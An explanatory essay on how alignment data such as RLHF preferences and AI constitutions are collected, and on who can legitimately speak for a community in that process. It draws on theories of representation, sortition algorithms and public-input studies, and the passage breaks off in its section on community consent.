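# Who legitimately speaks for a community when alignment data is collected

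## How human judgements enter AI models, and when they count as a community's

Alignment data are human judgements that developers use to shape how an AI model behaves. Preference data record which of two or more model answers a person judged better. Written principles, which some developers collect in a document called a constitution, describe good behaviour in general terms. Many of the people who supply these judgements speak only for themselves or apply a company's instructions. Sometimes a developer wants to know what a particular community thinks, such as a nation, a faith, an Indigenous people or disabled people, but can ask only a few members. The developer then treats those few as speaking for the rest, most of whom did not choose them and may not know they were consulted.

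A model that moderates a social network may have to classify a post as hateful or harmless when it contains an anti-gay slur that some gay and trans people now use affectionately among themselves. A developer who wants the group's view might ask three of its members. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) did much the same in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They recruited 21 annotators (people, usually paid, who label text or compare answers) through networks of Black, queer and women AI researchers. Each annotator labelled 100 posts containing one of three slurs, and seven of them also gave interviews. The three interviewed about the anti-gay slur gave no common answer. A trans interviewee did not use the word as their own and regarded it as belonging to cisgender gay men. Another view was that the harm lay in the speaker's intent, since the insult could be "any word really". There was also a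 worry that deleting a post to protect one reader would hurt others who use the word for their own reasons.

The labels diverged too. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance), was 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for a slur against Black people and 0.21 for one against women; 0.80 would count as high. Some of the disagreement comes from missing context. Two people gave opposite labels to a joke about lemonade because one took it to refer to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Chance and colleagues acknowledge that 21 people from AI research networks cannot show how divided these groups are at large. But they recruited from those networks partly to keep education and technical knowledge similar, and members of the same group still disagreed.

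Researchers often hope that judgements from members of a community will count as the community's. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024) had two gender-queer annotators judge each use of a slur. They explained that this gave gender-queer people a say in what counts as harmful to their own community, which is a larger claim than that the annotators knew the words well.

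### From a judgement to a model's behaviour

A large language model first learns to predict text from a vast body of human writing, and at that stage it reproduces whatever patterns the writing contains, insults included. Developers then adjust it. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps:

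1. Annotators rank several answers to the same prompt.
2. Where more than one annotator has ranked them, the developer combines the rankings, for instance by majority.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from the combined rankings to score any answer at all, including answers that no person has read.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

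Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model but learn from the same comparisons.

The second step can erase a disagreement. Suppose two of three annotators want the model to leave the post alone and one wants it flagged. Reward models commonly treat the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If the developer keeps the two-to-one split, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 0.7. If the developer keeps only the majority's verdict, the data no longer show that the annotators disagreed, and training widens the gap as far as the other examples allow.

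With a constitution, people write the principles and a model compares the answers. Anthropic, which published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, has Claude use it to produce training material: texts that help it learn the constitution, conversations in which the principles might matter, answers that fit them, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes training Claude models on synthetic documents and demonstration answers, as well as through reinforcement learning. A community that helps draft a principle therefore influences the model early in the process and through few words. If the principle requires respect for a faith, the model has to interpret "respect", and according to Coyne's analysis it does so from its pretraining text, most of which the faith's members did not write.

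Developers collect human judgements for AI models in three main ways. One is to pay a pool of annotators. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares platforms' terms, describes hiring workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Outsiders learn little about the instructions these workers receive. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a written account of how its models should behave, but Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that nobody outside the company knows exactly how it applies the document in data collection.

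People on public panels answer as members of the public. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of a series of prompts. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals and refused or deferred others. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had earlier drawn a model's principles themselves from public input.

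Invited representatives are fewer, and they usually have a title or a reputation. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these discussions may inform Claude's constitution, but it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* (2026), about 15 religious thinkers met the company in late March after informal invitations; one had received an e-mail, and another came through a friend of a friend.

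### What a community is, and whether anyone can act for it

Public health researchers have long needed a working definition of community, because they too must find someone to consult. MacQueen, McLellan and colleagues (2001), in *What is community?*, asked 25 African Americans in Durham, 26 gay men in San Francisco, 25 injection drug users in Philadelphia and 42 HIV vaccine researchers what the word meant. They derived a common definition from the answers: people with diverse characteristics who have social ties, share common perspectives and act together in particular places or settings. *Insights from the development of an online toolkit* (2026) still treats this as the usual definition, but adds that one person may belong to many communities at once. A trans woman who is Hindu and has epilepsy could answer a developer as a member of any of three groups, depending on what the developer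 asks.

For alignment data, a looser definition of community is more useful, because developers consult groups whose members have never acted together. Under this definition, a community is a set of people who share a place, an identity, a condition or an institution, and whom others treat as having a common stake. The drawback is that a group can have a common stake but no way to choose a spokesperson.

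*Beginning community engagement at a busy biomedical research programme* (Marsh, Kamuya and colleagues, 2008) summarises research ethics work by Weijer and Sharp, who tie the form of involvement to the kind of community. In their scheme, only a community with a legitimate political authority can give or refuse consent as a body. Consultation requires less, but the community's various parts must still be fairly and accurately represented. People who share little more than a disease may have no means of representation.

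An Indigenous nation with its own government, such as the Navajo Nation with its elected president and council, falls under consent. A developer that wants to know whether its model may retell ceremonial stories can ask an office with the authority to answer. Members may disagree with the answer, but they know which officials gave it and how to replace them.

Hinduism has many lineages, temples and teachers, and no office has authority over them all. When Anthropic sought a Hindu perspective, it consulted a monk (Ramesh 2026, *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics*). A monk can speak with authority about the teaching of one order and with knowledge about others, which is a good reason to ask one, but cannot commit Hindus as a whole to anything. In Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), an anthropologist warns that such consultations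 can favour some traditions and distort others.

It is even harder to say who speaks for people with epilepsy. Most have never met one another, and a patient charity's members are only those who chose to join. Weijer and Sharp conclude that community involvement matters less for groups like this, partly because research poses little risk to a group with few internal ties. That reasoning applies poorly to AI, because a medical researcher can decide not to run a study, but a general-purpose model will answer questions about epilepsy whether or not anyone has consulted people who have it.

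Researchers can sometimes build representation where none exists. Marsh and colleagues describe a research programme in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, that served about 240,000 residents. Chiefs had picked the members of some earlier advisory boards, and other existing channels risked leaving out women, young people and the most rural households. So the researchers surveyed local associations in ten locations. They found 569, with roughly one active member for every 11 residents, and had them nominate between 10 and 19 representatives for each location. This was the work needed in a single district, and doing the same for people across the world who share a diagnosis would probably take much more.

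### What it means to represent someone

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of "representation" in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which remains the usual starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists them with the standard for each, and four bear directly on alignment data.

Authorisation is when a group gives someone the right to speak for it. A tribal council does this when it votes to send a delegate to a developer's panel. If the developer instead finds a member of the tribe through a mailing list, that recruitment doesn't give the member the right to speak for the tribe.

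Accountability means that people can question, correct or remove whoever speaks for them. If the delegate endorses a principle the tribe dislikes, the tribe can demand an explanation or send someone else. A community has no such power over annotators who work anonymously for a contractor, because they answer to the contractor.

One way to represent people is to resemble them, which theorists call descriptive representation. An annotator pool represents Brazilians in this sense if its mix of ages, sexes and ethnicities matches Brazil's, and the closer the match, the better it represents them.

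Substantive representation means acting in someone's interest, and it depends on what the representative achieves. A lawyer without a disability represents wheelchair users in this sense by persuading a developer to stop its model from giving them condescending answers. Theorists disagree over whether "interest" means what people say they want or what would be good for them.

Pitkin also described symbolic representation, in which a person serves as an emblem of a group and is judged by whether the group accepts them. A robed monk in a company's meetings may represent a group in this way, whatever advice the monk gives.

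Someone can easily be a representative in one of these senses but not another. A panel chosen by lottery can closely resemble a country whose people have no power to dismiss its members. An elected bishop may have full authorisation but resemble almost none of the congregation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Andrew Rehfeld's much less demanding account, on which a person is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. For alignment data, that audience is the developer. On this account, a monk can become the representative of Hindus because a developer accepts him as one, without any Hindu having done anything. This often happens, but it gives Hindus no reason to accept the result.

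### Extending a judgement, giving evidence, exercising authority

Representation matters more for some uses of human judgement than for others. Coyne distinguishes three roles an annotator may play, and each gives the developer a different kind of reason to change its model.

Annotators in the role of extension apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. The designers may overrule any annotator's decision they think is wrong. In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also screened annotators for agreement with the researchers.

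When annotators' judgements serve as evidence, they tell designers something new, so ignoring them would be irrational. Coyne distinguishes evidence about facts, such as whether a stated dose of medicine is correct, from evidence about a community's views, such as whether its members find an expression offensive. On the dose, one pharmacist's judgement outweighs that of a hundred laypeople. On the expression, expertise counts differently, because the developer wants to know what people think. An annotator can help either by being good at detecting the community's opinion or by belonging to a pool that reflects it. A well-travelled monk might be excellent at detecting Hindu opinion, and a developer can use the monk's testimony for that reason without supposing that the monk speaks for anyone.

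Annotators in the role of authority give the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, even where the designers think them mistaken. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". A lone annotator has no such authority, because the public has not consented to the job or elected anyone to it. Coyne thinks a group can acquire some if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to give their decisions force. He argues that annotators could have this authority even over a developer that set up the process and pays them, since governments create independent agencies and then keep their distance from them, and a developer could do the same.

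Each role calls for a different way of collecting data, and the table condenses Coyne's recommendations.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | Quality checks | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | The designers' own answers; agreement among annotators | Majority verdict is usually enough |
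| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among annotators | Majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative pool, or people who know those views well | Would the community find this offensive? | Neither of those checks | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of those checks | Needs its own argument about fairness; majority rule is a starting point |

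A developer can most easily contradict itself in its quality checks. If annotators are applying company policy, an alpha of 0.15 means that the instructions have failed. If they are providing evidence of what gay and trans people think of a word, that low agreement may be the finding, and a developer who discards outliers until agreement rises has thrown away what it set out to measure. Checks that look neutral can also change the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from two datasets and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as a sign that many recorded answers are not real preferences. If they are right, keeping every answer is not a safe default either. But on the authority reading, a developer would need a better reason than cleaner data to remove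 those annotators, because doing so amounts to striking voters off a roll.

Under Coyne's recommendation, judgements of offensiveness count as evidence about a community's views. For the slur, that means asking many members of the group what they think and what they believe the group would think, then training the model on the distribution of answers. This does not settle what the model should do with a post that 60% of the group find harmless and 40% find hateful. Somebody has to choose, and if the developer wants to say that the community chose, it is making a claim about authority rather than evidence.

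Legitimacy, the quality that gives people reason to accept a decision even when they disagree with it, matters most when annotators serve as an authority. A developer that uses annotators to extend its own judgement is responsible for the result, and critics know whom to blame. Evidence can be good or bad whoever supplies it, and better evidence can correct it. But if the only reason to follow a panel is that it represents the community, a flaw in how it came to do so removes that reason. Coyne regards mixing authority with extension as inconsistent, because annotators whom the designers select for agreement and overrule at will are not independent of the designers. A developer that presents such a pool as the public's voice also appears to hand the public responsibility that the developer has kept.

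Coyne's account is incomplete for smaller communities. It bases authority on a random or representative selection of the general population, which suits questions such as whether a model should take sides in a national controversy. But a random sample of Canadians has no obvious standing to decide how a model should treat a Cree ceremony or a word that trans people use among themselves. A sample of the smaller group, its elected leaders, or the members whom the model's mistakes would hurt might have that standing.

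### Four positions on who may speak

People who accept that a community's word should count still disagree about who can speak for it. Some say a sample that mirrors the population has the best claim, because no interested party picks the speakers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, leaned towards the underlying idea when he said, as quoted in Fortune, that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. Others say that only representatives whom the community has chosen, and can remove, may speak for it. A third group says people with direct experience of the matter should speak, because they know things about it that randomly chosen people and officials are unlikely to know. A fourth group denies that anyone can speak for the community as a whole, and would have developers record what particular people said without attributing it to the community.

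## The case for a sample that mirrors the population

A developer that wants to know what Brazilians think of a model's answers could ask a thousand Brazilians chosen by lottery. Every Brazilian would have the same chance of being chosen, so nobody would be left out because of their views, and those chosen wouldn't owe their places to a party or patron. The developer could instead ask the government, a bishop or a well-known activist, but they all have their own interests in the reply and could decide which opinions to pass on.

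Governments already use sortition, or selection by lottery, to fill citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a policy question and make recommendations. Irish assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Procaccia, in *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, likens assembly members to legislators who have promised not to seek another term and can therefore vote as they think right. Political theorists put more weight on everyone's equal chance of being selected. The theorist Engelstad regards this equal chance as the strongest normative argument for sortition, according to Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*.

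A lottery also prevents people from being chosen for bad reasons. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, draw on philosophers who value randomness because it settles a choice between equally acceptable panels without favouritism, and because nobody can bribe a panel whose members are unpredictable. The religious thinkers who met Anthropic after an e-mail or a word from a friend may all have been excellent choices, but without a properly run lottery, an outsider cannot rule out that the company picked people it expected to find agreeable.

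Samples also show how opinion divides within a community, which a single spokesperson tends to hide. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), the polling firm YouGov surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between chatbot answers that leaned towards religion and tradition or towards secular reasoning, and between answers that stressed economic security or self-expression. People within each country differed widely, though the five countries looked much alike. Someone who told a developer what "Indians" prefer on these everyday questions would therefore have misrepresented many of them.

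### How a lottery with quotas works

Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly decline, so organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen residents and use an algorithm to draw the panel from those who accept. Graduates accept more often than other people, and a plain lottery among the volunteers would select too many of them. Organisers therefore set quotas. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, with similar limits for age, education and other characteristics relevant to the topic.

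Quotas can make it impossible to give every volunteer an equal chance of selection. Suppose eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a panel of four, and the quotas call for two of each. Both non-graduates are certain to serve, while the eight graduates compete for two places. An organiser could give those places to two friends and still meet the quotas. Flanigan and colleagues designed an algorithm called LEXIMIN to prevent this. Among all the lotteries that satisfy the quotas, it finds the one that makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible. In the example, each graduate gets a one in four chance. If several lotteries tie, it picks the one with the largest second-smallest chance, and so on.

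The choice of algorithm makes a large difference in practice. One assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, so an equal lottery would have given each a 6.4% chance. Under the algorithm that the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser, had been using, at least one volunteer had a chance of 0.03% or less. Under LEXIMIN, the lowest chance was 2.6%. Across ten assemblies, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of what an equal lottery would have given.

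These chances apply only to volunteers, though, so someone who never accepts an invitation has none. LEXIMIN can also represent groups without a quota poorly. Many lotteries give volunteers the same individual chances, and the method used to compute LEXIMIN produces one with only a few different panels. De Azevedo and Gölz removed one category of quotas at a time, such as age, and checked how often the panels still met those quotas. For a fair fraction of the features, algorithms of the LEXIMIN type had no chance of meeting them. Their alternative gives every panel that satisfies the quotas the same probability, and it worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. A community without a quota would probably do better under this method, but it still has no guaranteed place.

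### From 1,127 public statements to 75 clauses

*Collective Constitutional AI* describes the best-known attempt to take a model's principles from a cross-section of the public. In 2023, researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but had no quota for race because the company's tools did not track it.

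The researchers admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. They added this screen after pilots without it attracted junk submissions. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of a product is a much weaker requirement than having recently both talked and read about the technology. The sample probably overrepresented people who follow AI, and quotas on age or income would not correct for that.

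Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. Some of these removals were judgements of substance. For example, moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a change to the constitution could not give the model that ability.

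To choose among the rest, the researchers sorted participants into two clusters by how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. They scored each statement $s$ by multiplying together the estimated share of each cluster $g$ that agreed with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

They call this group-aware consensus. A statement with 95% support in the larger cluster and 75% in the smaller scores about 0.71. A statement with 86% support in each cluster scores about 0.74, although fewer people support it overall. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have passed.

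The researchers chose that cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought training was more likely to succeed with a document of similar length. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution and kept the 95 highest-scoring public statements, so the cut-off did not reflect any view about how much agreement is enough. They then merged overlapping statements by hand and reworded each as an instruction, which produced 75 clauses.

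*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The process was stricter in one respect, since a statement needed the support of at least 72% of each cluster to pass. This threshold protects a large bloc of dissenters but does little for a small community whose members are scattered across both clusters, because they could all object to a statement and barely lower its support in either one.

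The scoring also favours uncontroversial statements. The participant and seed statements included one that AI should put the common good above individual preferences and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the clusters, so the constitution leaves out both and contains no direct guidance from the public on how a model should weigh liberty against the common good.

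The public constitution gives the mirror view some support. It includes a clause asking for answers that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, and Anthropic's had no close equivalent. A model trained on the public version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's in all nine areas tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, and did about equally well on language and mathematics. So a general sample can raise a minority's concerns without anyone inviting that minority's leaders. It is unknown whether disabled participants wrote the clause, because the researchers chose not to analyse the input by demographic group. They also did not directly measure whether the model followed its clauses, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) still noted a year later.

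The researchers' starting statements included one asking the AI to respect non-Western perspectives and one asking it to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, but none of the 75 clauses mentions either. By contrast, three clauses of Anthropic's constitution deal expressly with non-Western audiences. A sample of American adults had no particular reason to insist on such clauses, and the people who might have were outside the population being sampled. The researchers warned against treating the result as the view of people elsewhere, and said they did not want to claim that the input "spoke for" particular demographics.

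### Annotators who resemble a population

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to preference data in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They hired 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The participants talked with 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing, often controversial ones, and rated the answers. The researchers matched the British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, although some skew remained. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. Even so, the participants as a whole were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

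PRISM records who gave each rating, so Kirk and colleagues could test how much the make-up of a panel matters. They repeatedly drew groups of participants, treated the model each group rated highest on average as its choice, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. Groups of only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over tended to choose models that left outsiders worse off.

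In the American data, panels of 100 white people appeared to choose models that suited the whole population better than those chosen by representative panels of the same size, but non-white people did worse under the all-white panels. A representative panel may therefore not be the best way to maximise average satisfaction, so the case for one has to rest partly on fairness to the people who lose out. No model would have been the first choice of most participants, since even the most popular had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer.

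Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released, is much larger, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries as their survey. The annotators came through a data-labelling platform, which paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each country the researchers also built a subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people altogether. They avoid calling these subsets representative, because the YouGov samples also matched education and region.

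Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that the answers annotators choose between often leave out traditional values. Even a perfectly representative group of annotators cannot express a view if the developer offers no answer that reflects it. Someone grieving might want a reply that affirms their faith, but if all the candidate answers are secular, the data will record a preference for one secular answer over another. When the researchers had models produce four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, averaged across models, contained even one that leaned towards traditional values. Asking a single model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Models trained on comparisons from the more varied sets learned far more reliably to favour either traditional or secular answers.

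### A lottery over annotators

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, brought sortition into training. They started from the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable comparisons and set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel could differ from its population share by up to a tenth of that share, so a group that makes up 20% of adults needed between 18% and 22% of the seats. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. They then used LEXIMIN to set up a lottery over the possible panels.

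Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, comes in two versions. Both start from the average loss $L_i(\theta)$ on the comparisons of annotator $i$. The loss measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ fits that annotator's choices, and averaging it stops people who rated more answers from counting for more. The hard-panel version draws one panel $S$ of $k$ people and trains only on their data:

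$$\text{Hard}_S(\theta)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}L_i(\theta)$$

The soft-panel version keeps everyone but weights each annotator by $\pi_i$, their chance of selection in the lottery:

$$\text{Soft}(\theta)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i L_i(\theta)$$

The soft objective is the average of the hard objective over all the panels the lottery might draw. Annotator $i$ sits on the panel with probability $\pi_i$ and contributes $L_i(\theta)$ only when seated, so their average contribution is $\pi_i L_i(\theta)$. Adding these up and dividing by $k$ gives the soft objective. In the earlier example of ten volunteers, each non-graduate has a weight of 1 and each graduate a weight of ¼. The weights add up to four, the number of seats.

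Sana and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes this way and tested them against the 75 clauses of the public constitution. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the trained models' answers five times per question. At the largest size, 8 billion parameters, the hard-panel version beat the version trained on the full pool 61.8% of the time. The soft-panel version beat it 52.0% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The hard-panel version also beat a model trained on PRISM's own representative American sample 57.6% of the time.

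The hard panel did much better than the soft one, which is odd because the soft objective is the average of the hard objective. But this equality is between training objectives, so it doesn't guarantee that the resulting models will perform alike. Repetition may also matter. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so they went through the full pool's 57,750 comparisons twice but the hard panel's 5,737 about 20 times. Sana and colleagues retrained the hard-panel model with fewer steps and found the same order, with slightly smaller gaps.

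The remaining factor is chance in who was drawn. The 61.8% result comes from training on a single panel of 145 people, and its confidence interval (60.2% to 63.4%) does not include the variation from drawing a different panel. The soft result doesn't depend on one draw, so it is probably the better guide to what demographic weighting achieves by itself, and it shows a small effect.

### Resemblance without membership

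Only 56 of the 145 people on the hard panel were in the United States, while 27 were in the United Kingdom and 62 were elsewhere. The quotas covered seven attributes of American adults but did not require people to live in the United States. Sana and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a compromise that gave them a larger pool to draw from.

A Catholic widow in Leeds might fill a place on this panel because her age, religion and schooling fit the American quotas. If those attributes explain most of the differences in what people want from a model, her judgements are reasonable evidence about Americans who share them. In Coyne's terms, she could be a source of evidence about a community's views without belonging to it. Survey researchers make a similar assumption when they give extra weight to the few young men who answered to make up for those who didn't, although those young men at least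 live in the country being surveyed.

PRISM gives some reason to doubt the assumption across borders. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using only American participants, one model fell four places from its overall position. Another fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a third rose seven in Africa. These shifts may partly reflect what people in each place chose to talk about, but they suggest that location carries information a developer should keep.

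However, the mostly foreign panel matched principles written by Americans better than an actual American sample did. This supports using substitutes less than it seems to, because many of the 75 clauses are about honesty, friendliness, impartiality or respect, which people in Britain can want as much as Americans do. A British widow's views on gun ownership or health insurance would be a much less reliable guide to those of American widows. Sana and colleagues did not test the panel on questions where Americans and others are known to differ.

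The substitution fails more plainly as a claim to authority. The argument from equal chances is that everyone who must live with a decision had the same opportunity to make it. When a seat goes to someone in Leeds, no American fills it, and Americans decide nothing through her. If the developer calls the result "what Americans chose", it claims the consent of people it did not ask. Sana and colleagues do not make that claim, and they write that demographic representativeness is not a complete account of democratic legitimacy.

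The other projects have the same problem in a milder form. Their annotators did belong to the countries they stood for, at least in the matched samples. But the survey company, Prolific and the labelling platform all supplied people who had already signed up for this sort of work. Nobody first invited randomly chosen members of the public, as the organisers of a citizens' assembly do. An American who had never heard of these companies had no chance of selection. The samples may therefore resemble a population to some degree, which can be tested, but they lack the equal chance of selection that gives sortition much of its moral appeal.

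Flanigan and colleagues describe the ideal assembly as a small version of society whose members hear competing arguments and question them, so that its conclusions approximate what everyone would think after doing the same. Annotators usually judge answers alone, in minutes, without any discussion. *Collective Constitutional AI* suggests that deliberation between its participants might have produced a more reflective public voice. Even good deliberation may not be enough, since the philosopher Cristina Lafont denies that other citizens should defer to a panel merely because its members resemble them.

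### When the community is one per cent of the population

A mirror of the whole population contains very little of a small community. If a group makes up 1% of adults, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of its members. Suppose five of the ten find an expression offensive. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{10}}\approx 0.31$$

so the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. (The formula is rough for so few people, but a better one would not rescue the estimate.) The developer has learned almost nothing about whether most of the group objects.

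A random panel with only ten members of a community may include nobody from a minority within it. If a fifth of the community belongs to a particular sect or speaks a particular dialect, the chance that none of the ten does is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. A smaller panel can miss the whole community. For example, a random panel of 145 people has about a 23% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

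Larger general samples are an expensive remedy. To reduce the margin of error to ten points for a group that makes up 1% of the population, a developer would need about 96 of its members, and therefore a sample of roughly 9,600 people. A five-point margin would take more than 38,000. Even a precise estimate gives the group little influence if the developer then combines everyone's answers. If the whole group rejects an answer that everyone else accepts, approval falls only from 100% to 99%, so the other 99% would decide, for example, whether a model should use a slur aimed at that group.

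Adding more quotas doesn't solve this either. Organisers can reserve a place for a group they have thought of, but communities are often defined by a combination of attributes, such as older Muslim women who live alone. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out that the number of quotas needed to cover every combination of features can grow exponentially, until no panel can satisfy them all. Seven attributes with four categories each produce 16,384 combinations, more than a hundred for every seat on a panel of 145. Sana and colleagues set quotas on one attribute at a time, which is practical, but a panel can meet all of those quotas and still include no older Muslim women who live alone.

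Defenders of a sample that mirrors the population can fairly reply that a developer can oversample, recruiting many more members of a small group than its share of the population would supply. With 400 people who have epilepsy, it could estimate that group's views to within about five percentage points. It could then weight those answers down when estimating the views of the whole country, so that the group counts only in proportion to its size. For questions that mainly concern people with epilepsy, it could convene a separate panel drawn only from them. The case for sortition doesn't depend on the population being a nation, and a lottery among people with epilepsy still avoids letting the head of a charity choose who speaks for them.

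But before anyone can hold that lottery, someone has to decide who is eligible. Requiring a diagnosis would exclude people who have seizures but cannot get to a specialist. Relying on self-description would include someone whose last seizure was in childhood. A parent may know better than anyone how a model should talk to a severely affected child, but it is unclear whether that parent is a member of the community. These definitions produce different populations, and a panel can mirror any of them perfectly, so choosing its members at random doesn't settle which definition is right.

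Categories cause problems even when participants describe themselves. Kirk and colleagues let people state their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no list fits everyone, but then had to group the answers for analysis. Sana and colleagues set no quotas for people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say", because those answers were too sparse or ambiguous to match to a target. This kept the lottery feasible, but people who fitted none of the listed categories had no guaranteed share of the panel for that attribute.

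Reserved places also give people a reason to misdescribe themselves. In the example of ten volunteers, a graduate who claims not to have a degree competes with two others for two places, which raises the graduate's chance of selection from one in four to two in three. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that under LEXIMIN some volunteers can guarantee their selection by misreporting their features, because the algorithm raises low chances without limiting high ones. The incentive is strongest to claim membership of the rare categories that oversampling is meant to help. An organiser can ask for proof, but then has to decide what counts as proof of being trans, Hindu or Cree.

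Some communities have already decided who belongs to them. A First Nation that keeps a membership list could let a developer draw names from it, and the resulting panel would have a far better claim to mirror the nation than one recruited from people who ticked a box on a survey company's form. The developer would need permission from the nation's government to use the list, and would rely on that government to say who belongs.

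## The case for representatives chosen by the community

A First Nation's government that can share its membership list with a developer can also answer the developer's questions, because it has a council, elections and a procedure for settling disputes among its members. A developer who instead draws a hundred names from the list and trains a model on their replies hasn't let the nation decide its answer together.

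Supporters of community-chosen representatives argue that when a community has its own way of making decisions, a developer who samples its members instead takes the decision away from it, even if the sample is perfect and the developer means well. Countries would not accept this treatment. A poll may show that most Canadians want a trade agreement, but however good the sample, it doesn't commit Canada to one, because that decision belongs to Canada's parliament and government. The pollster also chooses the question, the timing and the possible answers, and people in the sample can only reply. A government can reject the question, ask what the other side will do with the answer, insist on conditions and withdraw if the other side breaks them.

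Some risks also fall on a whole group, so no single member can accept them for the rest. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, an article on trials of whole groups such as villages or classrooms, gives the example of research into the genetic causes of breast cancer among Ashkenazi Jews. Even if researchers keep every participant anonymous, readers may come to believe that Ashkenazi Jews in general are prone to the disease. Similarly, a Cree annotator who approves a model's retelling of a sacred story exposes every other Cree person to the consequences.

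### Which communities can give consent

Weijer and Emanuel (2000), in *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, set out to decide when researchers need more than the consent of individuals. Their method has five steps:

1. Identify the features of communities that matter for research, such as whether they have a political authority.
2. Use those features to sort communities into types.
3. List the protections a community could have.
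4. Link each protection to the features a community needs in order to use it.
5. Work out which protections suit each type.

Depending on the community, researchers then owe it consultation and consent, consultation alone, or nothing beyond the usual protection of individuals.

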